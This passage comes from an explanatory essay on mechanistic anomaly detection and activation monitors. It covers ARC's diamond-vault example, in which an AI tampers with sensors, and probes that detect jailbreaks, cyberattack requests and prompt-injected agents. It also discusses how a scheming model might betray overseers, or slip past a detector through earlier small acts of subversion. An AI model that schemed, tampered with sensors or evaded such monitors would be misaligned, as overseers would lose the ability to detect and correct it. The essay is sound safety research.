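| Mistral, sentiment | no | 0.49 |

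Detection can succeed when the usual answer flips, and it can fail when the answer stays the same. EleutherAI's plots suggest why detection was easy on Population with Mistral. In a middle layer, Alice's and Bob's questions separated along the direction in which activations varied most. Easy and hard questions separated along a different direction, and so did true and false answers. The new reason therefore produced a large displacement that was distinct from the effects of difficulty and truth.

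One could measure how much the flip contributes by comparing detectors on trusted and test sets with equal shares of true and false answers. For Population, this would require different questions, such as whether a small town has more than 1,000 inhabitants.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

These experiments measure whether Bob's hard questions score higher than Alice's. To use a detector, its builder would also have to choose a threshold using the trusted set. Mallen and colleagues mention in a footnote that this could be difficult, because the detector should treat Alice's hard questions as normal but has seen only easy ones. Neither paper reports how many of Alice's hard questions such a threshold would flag.

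Suppose the internal state has one activation for difficulty and another for the character. On the trusted set, both have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and they vary independently. A hard question raises the first by 3, and Bob's name raises the second by 3. A typical hard question from Alice then has a Mahalanobis distance of 3/0.5 = 6, and one from Bob has a distance of √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5.

If the activations are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, the AUROC for these two kinds of question is about 0.96. But a threshold of about 3, which 99% of trusted questions fall below, flags nearly all of Alice's hard questions as well as Bob's. Difficulty greatly increases the distance because the trusted questions are all easy, so their activations hardly vary along the difficulty direction.

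### Ten anomalies in a million queries

Even a threshold that allows for the shift can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a model answers a million queries, of which ten are anomalies. The table assumes that the scores of the anomalies and of the other queries each follow a normal distribution, with equal spread, and that the AUROC is 0.95.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Anomalies detected | Share of alarms that are real |
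|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 5 of 10 | 0.05% |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 7 or 8 of 10 | 0.015% |

Even a detector that caught all ten anomalies would find one per thousand alarms at a false positive rate of 1%, and one per five thousand at 5%. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a quick automatic check, but not if a person has to investigate each one. False alarms would outnumber the anomalies unless the false positive rate were 0.001% or lower.

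### Monitors under ordinary shift

Most activation monitors that companies use or test are probes trained on both harmless and harmful inputs. This task is easier than mechanistic anomaly detection, which has no labelled anomalies to learn from, but ordinary shift still causes these monitors serious problems.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with computer code, often to nearly a million tokens (words or parts of words). A probe scores each token, and the results depended on how it combined the scores.

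| Combined score | Harmless prompts flagged, short → long | Attacks missed, short → long |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% → 0.5% | 14% → 99% |
| Highest scores of single tokens | 1.1% → 82% | 10% → 0% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 0.7% → 1.2% | 9% → 3% |

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest score instead gives every extra token a chance to cause a false alarm. The model may well process the request as it would in a short prompt, so these failures needn't involve any change in its mechanism. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources.

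Thresholds can fail even when the prompts aren't unusually long. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. In the example with a million queries, 27% would mean 270,000 false alarms instead of 50,000.

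Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but on Llama 3, MTK detected only 0.2% of one type of jailbreak, despite an AUROC of 0.92 for that type. On Llama 2, its detection rate for the same type rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The attacks' scores were concentrated just below the threshold, which the AUROC doesn't show.

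Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found similar problems with monitors for a language-model agent that read malicious instructions in the output of its tools. Thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases produced them in 19% to 20%. At a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, one monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the malicious instructions. Gao cautions that 38 cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

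Repeated checks make this worse. If each of n independent checks has a false positive rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, this is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty. Gao gives the minimum number of independent normal cases needed to guarantee a given rate with 95% confidence. For a rate of 5% it is 59, and the same formula gives about 300,000 for the 0.001% in the earlier example. The guarantee requires these cases to come from the same distribution as the cases in use.

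Some signals still predict a model's mistakes after a shift. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a fixed probe predicted a model's mistakes better than the model's own confidence did. It kept this advantage in all six models tested when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed, and in five of the six when two changes occurred together.

*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors using the rate at which a model accepts words that another model proposes. On clean prompts, the average rate ranged from 0.68 for summaries to 0.83 for maths problems, but on triggered prompts it was far below this range. The paper concludes that shift mainly affects where the threshold should be, and recommends setting it on representative traffic. This works for rare anomalies, because ten in a million barely affect the threshold. But if a new reason became common at the same time as the shift,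 the detector would classify it as normal under the new threshold.

### A test with four groups

Erik Jenner writes in his post on experimental work that the shift between trusted and normal untrusted inputs is one factor that can make a detection task harder. Researchers could measure its effect with the quirky models, using one group of questions for each combination of input and reason.

| | Old reason | New reason |
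|---|---|---|
| **Old kind of input** | Alice, easy | Bob, easy |
| **New kind of input** | Alice, hard | Bob, hard |

EleutherAI had prepared all four groups but tested its detectors only on the hard questions. A fuller test would set the threshold to flag 1% of Alice's easy questions, then report the share of unseen questions flagged in each group. If a mechanistic anomaly detector works as intended, that share should differ between the columns but not between the rows.

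The test should also report the AUROC for Bob's easy questions against Alice's hard ones, because that comparison puts the new reason and the new kind of input in different groups. In the example with two activations, both groups have a typical distance of 6, so the AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.96 when all the questions were hard. Repeating the test while changing only the difficulty, only the names or only the share of true answers would show which shift causes the false alarms.

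Bob's easy questions are partly new inputs, since his name never occurs in the trusted set. One remedy, as with backdoors, is to compare the model with a second one in which the test names swap roles while the four trusted names stay Alice-like. The same prompt then calls for the correct answer in one model and the faulty rule in the other, so its wording can't explain why a detector flags it in only one of them.

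The detector could still be reacting to the model's representation of Bob-like names, as it may have done with modular addition. As a control, a third model could learn to recognise the same names but use them only for something harmless, such as ending its answer with a full stop.

The four groups can also show whether a broader trusted set helps. The table gives typical distances in the two-activation example for two trusted sets, one with only easy questions and one where half the questions are hard.

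| Question | Trusted set all easy | Trusted set half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, easy | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alice, hard | 6 | 0.9 |
| Bob, easy | 6 | 6.1 |
| Bob, hard | 8.5 | 6.1 |

If the trusted set includes hard questions, difficulty becomes part of the normal variation, and only Bob's questions remain far from the rest. But someone has to verify that the model answered those hard questions for the normal reason. The experiment used only easy questions because, in practice, people may be unable to check the hard ones.

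## Should a harmless new way of reaching a result count as an anomaly?

A trusted set can include hard questions, but not situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the vault story's past cases. Now a thief is coming, and the model predicts that the diamond will look safe under two different plans. In one, a new kind of wall stops the thief. In the other, the thief takes the diamond while the cameras show an old recording. If the model computes its predictions from these events, both predictions have a reason that played no role in the trusted set, so both are mechanistic anomalies. ARC acknowledges that a detector might flag a creative defence just as it would flag tampering.

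The type of dataset shift doesn't separate the two plans either, since for the model both are covariate shifts.

Vaniver argued in a comment on ARC's post that this problem is central, because the most important uses of AI will work for unusual reasons. A new drug can't cure a cancer "for the normal reason" if nothing has ever cured that cancer. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but may stay healthy for a new reason. The dispute is largely about whether anyone can make this distinction precise.

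### More data and a changing world

Xu told Filan that the task splits into two problems. In the in-distribution problem, new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set. A detector can then flag every mechanism that the trusted set doesn't contain. People inspect each flagged case, and if it is harmless, they add its mechanism to the normal list. With a million trusted inputs, Xu expects a false positive rate of around one in a million, because a much more common mechanism would almost certainly have appeared in the trusted set.

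This estimate works for one rare mechanism, but there may be many. Suppose that 1,000 harmless mechanisms each occur once in a million inputs. Each has a 37% chance of being absent from a trusted set of a million, so the expected false positive rate is

1,000 × 0.000001 × 0.37 = 0.00037

or 370 in a million. With ten million trusted inputs, it falls below one in ten million. More data still solves the problem, but it may take more than Xu's estimate suggests.

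The out-of-distribution problem arises when the world changes. In Xu's example, all the training data come from before 2023 and the model runs in 2024. If the explanation of the model's behaviour relies on the year being earlier than 2023, the detector flags every input. Collecting more old data doesn't help, because none of it comes from 2024.

A new year is usually harmless, but it can affect a model's behaviour. Filan mentioned Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which argued with users who insisted that the year was 2023.

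People could inspect the first input from 2024 and add the new year to the list. Inspection is harder when a model has to respond quickly to a new situation with a plan people don't understand. If a meteor is heading for Earth, Xu wants an AI system to do something unprecedented to deflect it, but the system might instead use the distraction to start a rebellion. Filan imagined a case where the devil appears and the only way to keep the diamond safe is to beat him at chess. Xu agreed that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building a wall, and called this the heart of the out-of-distribution problem.

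### Reasons that an explanation can leave out

ARC proposes a rule for cases where a model may have several separate reasons to predict a safe-looking diamond. The detector's builder doesn't know which reasons are bad, but believes that the bad ones together account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on trusted data. The detector flags a new input if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain the model's prediction on it.

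For example, suppose that this trusted set does contain some attempted thefts:

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.70 |
| A guard stops the thief | 0.2995 |
| The thief's drill jams | 0.0005 |

If ε is 0.001, a plausibly good set has to explain 0.999 of the cases. The first two reasons explain 0.9995, so a set can leave out the third. The detector therefore flags a case in which the drill jams, although this is harmless and has happened before. If ε is 0.0001, a set has to explain 0.9999, so it must include all three reasons, and so the detector accepts the case.

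Lowering ε can also force the detector to accept tampering. If tampering accounted for 0.0005 of the trusted cases, the detector would have to accept it at ε = 0.0001. To get both kinds of case right, ε has to be at least the combined share of the bad reasons and smaller than the share of every harmless one. No such value exists if tampering is more common than the rarest harmless reason.

Under this rule, the detector accepts the X-ray with both a sticker and the shadow typical of pneumonia, even though the sticker is new. Every plausibly good set has to include the shadow, which is enough to explain the answer.

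ARC describes a more extreme false alarm, in which ε is one in a billion and a billion equally common reasons explain why the diamond appears safe. A set of reasons can then leave out any one of them, so the detector can't distinguish the omitted reason from tampering. ARC calls such failures mild and manageable, but in this example the detector would flag every trusted case that depends on a single reason. Halving ε would stop these false alarms, if tampering is rare enough to allow it. ARC also suggests asking the AI for plans whose reasons occur in more normal proportions.

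No value of ε helps with the new wall. None of the trusted cases include it, so a plausibly good set can always leave it out.

### For the normal reason, for any reason

Xu's proposed fix requires the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but allows it to be in the vault "for any reason". The link from the diamond to the camera must be the usual one, but the events that kept the diamond safe can be new.

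With one sensor, a detector can't tell where along the chain of causes the diamond comes in. ARC therefore adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose that the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, and that each sensor reports it in half of them. If the sensors were independent, both would report it 25% of the time. In fact both do so 50% of the time, because the diamond causes both readings. The detector looks for the reason behind this agreement:

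1. It considers sets of reasons that explain at least 1 − ε of the agreement between the sensors on trusted data.
2. It keeps only the sets that also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new input.
3. It flags the input if one of the remaining sets doesn't explain why both sensors report a diamond together.

Xu illustrates this with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. A thief is coming, and pulling the first three levers together builds a wall. The fourth makes the first sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the second. A search for the cheapest plan would choose tampering with both sensors for $2 over building the wall for $3.

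If the model chooses the wall, any set that explains the separate readings must include the fact that the wall keeps the diamond safe. To explain the trusted data, the set must also include the usual link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors. Together, this fact and the link explain why both sensors report a diamond, so the detector accepts the plan even though the wall is new.

If the model chooses levers 4 and 5, a set can include each lever's effect on its own sensor but leave out the levers' joint effect. Simultaneous false readings are very rare in the trusted data. If each sensor gives a false reading in one case in 1,000, independently of the other, both do so in one case in a million. Leaving out the joint effect therefore makes almost no difference on the trusted data, but it leaves the sensors' agreement on the new input unexplained, so the detector flags the plan.

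Xu conceded that it sounds contradictory to explain why each sensor is on without explaining why both are on. The idea makes more sense if the explanation is a set of statistical estimates instead of a logical proof, because an estimate can keep each sensor's average and drop the covariance between them.

ARC proposes a similar test in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 200 steps to travel from a sensor at position (25, 25) to one at (75, 75). In training, signals 200 steps apart always come from a single glider. The detector should recognise when two separate gliders happen to produce the same signals. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes the general approach as searching for the reason behind particular correlations in a model's output.

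Filan objected that tampering also has a common cause, the AI's wish to make both sensors report a diamond. Xu replied that an explanation has to include how the action works, and wanting a result doesn't guarantee getting it. In ARC's version, a set can also include a thief's effect on each sensor but leave out the thief as a reason the sensors agree.

A replica is harder to rule out. If it has the right look and weight, then "an object like this is on the plate" explains the agreement between the sensors as well as "the diamond is on the plate" does. ARC expects real situations to involve many more relationships than these two sensors do, which could narrow down the cause. But it had postponed work on the method until it knew more about how explanations would work.

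Changing the sensors creates another difficulty. If someone adds a sixth camera to the existing five, Xu would keep using the first five cameras to define a safe diamond until people had collected a new trusted set with all six. This should work for gradual changes, but not if someone replaces all the cameras at once.

### Nanobots and half-finished plans

In the series of posts *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that anyone can draw a boundary between tampering and harmless novelty. In one example, a thief sends a swarm of nanobots to snatch the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition could count this as the usual reason the diamond is safe while excluding tampering.

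Others at ARC expected false alarms only in outlandish cases like this one. Matolcsi suspects that even a slightly different drill would cause one, but adds that the disagreement means little while no algorithm exists. A 2025 reply from someone at ARC listed false alarms among the most serious objections.

Matolcsi describes as clever another of ARC's ideas for distinguishing tampering from defence. Half-finished tampering tends to leave the sensors in disagreement, while a half-finished defence usually loses the diamond. The detector would therefore remove parts of a plan and check whether the model still predicts consistent sensor readings. The table shows how this check could succeed or fail.

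| Full plan | Possible result of removing half | Do the sensors agree? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the vault and guard it | the thief takes the diamond | yes | correctly accepted |
| Tamper with two cameras | only one shows a diamond | no | correctly flagged |
| Hire someone to tamper with both | both show a diamond, or neither does | yes | wrongly accepted |
| Protect the diamond and both cameras from a thief who wants to tamper | the thief tampers with one camera | no | wrongly flagged |

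In the case of the hired helper, one might remove parts of the explanation for why the plan works instead of parts of the plan. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. If the explanation for why the diamond is safe includes the fact that gravity is constant, it is unclear what the model should predict when that fact is removed. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges the problem with the tampering thief and has no solution.

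Christiano is more optimistic about telling mechanisms apart. One of his examples is a test for prime numbers that checks whether xⁿ − x is divisible by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which pass for a different reason. A small change to the test separates the two groups efficiently. He wrote that in every case he knew of with two clearly distinct mechanisms, an efficient method could distinguish them.

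This is encouraging, but it doesn't answer Matolcsi's objection. Mathematicians agree on which numbers are prime, so they know which boundary the test has to find. In the nanobot example, people first have to decide whether the defence and an ordinary day in the vault share a mechanism.

### A betrayal for the usual reason

Matolcsi's other main objection concerns a schemer, a model that behaves well only while doing so serves its own goals. It always does whatever is most useful for gaining power. In training that means helping people, and later it may mean betraying them, so it arguably betrays them for the same reason it helped them. A definition of the usual reason that is broad enough to avoid most false alarms may therefore also cover the betrayal.

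Christiano's answer to a similar objection resembles Xu's argument about the day-50 check, but relies on the ε rule. If the model always decides to tell the truth on trusted inputs, an explanation can replace this decision with a constant and still account for all the trusted behaviour. That explanation fails when the model decides to lie. A broader explanation, "the model seeks power", covers both decisions, but the detector still flags the output because one plausibly good explanation that fails is enough.

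The argument is convincing as long as the decision never varied in the trusted set. Matolcsi points out that a schemer may already have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion. If these made up 0.5% of the trusted cases and ε were 0.1%, an explanation with the constant would no longer be plausibly good. The detector might then accept a later betrayal.

Even when the method works and catches the betrayal, it also produces the false alarm in 2024. Christiano's reply therefore answers the objection about schemers but makes the objection about harmless novelty more serious.

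### Living with false alarms

If a flag only triggers a review, a detector may not need to distinguish harmless novelty from tampering. ARC suggests that for deceptive models it may be acceptable to flag unfamiliar situations and have humans oversee them. It also argues that an AI barred from some new methods could still outperform people, because it could use any plan that leaves the usual link to the cameras intact, even one that is hard to understand.

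Johnston and colleagues propose using detectors on training signals so that people can investigate or discard the anomalous ones. A false alarm then wastes a training example or some of a reviewer's time. But if people discarded every unfamiliar example without looking at it, the trusted set would never grow to include the harmless ones.

Reviewing flagged inputs is less useful when a change affects every input at once. On the first day of a new year, a detector that reacts to the date would flag every input, so a betrayal that day would be no easier to find than without a detector. Reviewers may also be unable to judge the flagged cases. ARC warns that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes situations, as it might if the AI were about to deflect a meteor.

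### How finely to describe a mechanism

Whether the wall counts as an anomaly depends on how one describes the model's usual reason for predicting a safe-looking diamond. The table compares four descriptions of that reason.

| Usual reason | Ordinary day | New wall | Old recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan makes the cameras show a diamond | accept | accept | accept |
| Light from the diamond reaches the cameras | accept | accept | flag |
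| Nobody tries to steal the diamond, and its light reaches the cameras | accept | flag | flag |
| The model has exactly the same activations as in a trusted case | flag | flag | flag |

The first description is too coarse because it covers tampering. "The AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is competent" applies to both an honest guard and a cheat. Matolcsi calls explanations of this kind teleological, meaning that they appeal to someone's goal. People often rely on them, for example when they expect food on a shop's shelves because competent employees have the job of putting it there, even if they don't know how it gets delivered. Explanations that involve people or other AI systems can hardly avoid appealing to goals.

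The last description is too fine-grained. Different prompts almost always produce different activations in a language model, so every covariate shift that brings new prompts would count as an anomaly, and so would an ordinary day's prompts. Sun's addition problems showed the same dependence on the level of description in a real model, where the number of families changed with how much similarity was required to group cases together.

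The ε rule doesn't remove this dependence, because the shares change with how finely the explanation divides the reasons. In the earlier example, a guard stopped the thief in 0.2995 of the trusted cases. Suppose those cases involve 300 equally common types of drill, and the explanation treats each type as a separate reason. Each reason then has a share just below 0.001, so at ε = 0.001 a set can leave out any one of them. The detector would flag every case in which a guard stopped the thief, as well as the jammed drills, which together make up 30% of the trusted set. If the explanation merges all the reasons into "the plan worked", their share is 1 and the detector flags nothing, not even tampering.

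If a set of reasons could exclude single cases at will, it could always leave out the new input and still explain the trusted data. ARC therefore requires sets of reasons to work like selections of terms from a sum, not like a classifier that can include or exclude any case. This restriction helps, but it doesn't determine what the terms should be.

The AI researcher Ramana Kumar raised the opposite worry, that an explanation in terms of a model's circuits might still apply after the diamond has gone. For example, circuits that seem to track whether an object stays in place may do so only on the trusted data. Christiano replied that this would matter only if every plausibly good explanation still applied, and he asked for a concrete example, though he suspected that none was possible. Neither side can settle the matter without an agreed definition of an explanation.

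The second description in the table gives the verdicts people want, but they chose it because they care about the diamond. A commenter on Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) argues that even a complete account of a model's computation wouldn't determine which distinctions matter for alignment. This seems right, and the two-sensor method can be understood as an attempt to choose those distinctions by identifying the diamond as the common cause of sensor readings that people already use.

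Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully decomposing models into components, and that its new work includes describing models' cognition at different levels of abstraction. Anyone using this approach for anomaly detection would still have to check that the chosen level distinguishes a defence from tampering.

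### ARC's position in 2026

ARC has mostly set mechanistic anomaly detection aside and now treats it as an optional part of its agenda, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) by Michael Winer, an ARC researcher who was not speaking for the whole organisation. Winer can't say how it would work, and writes that nobody has turned the hope for it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Many of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible.

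The organisation now concentrates on explaining why models perform well in training and using those explanations to estimate how often the models would fail badly. Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, wants explanations that capture all the structure a model has learned. People would then choose what to ask about. In a discussion of the new plan, Christiano suggested estimating the chance that investigating an incident would reveal something horribly wrong. This estimate should rise sharply when a model starts to take over.

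This approach could avoid many false alarms about harmless novelty. Investigators would find nothing wrong with a new wall that works as intended, so the estimate should stay low however unusual the wall is. Christiano acknowledges that the approach would fail if a model could take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. Researchers would then have to refer to the causes of their observations, for example by defining the diamond as whatever produces certain regular patterns in the sensor readings. Christiano has some ideas about why that should work, but calls them "far from a complete story".
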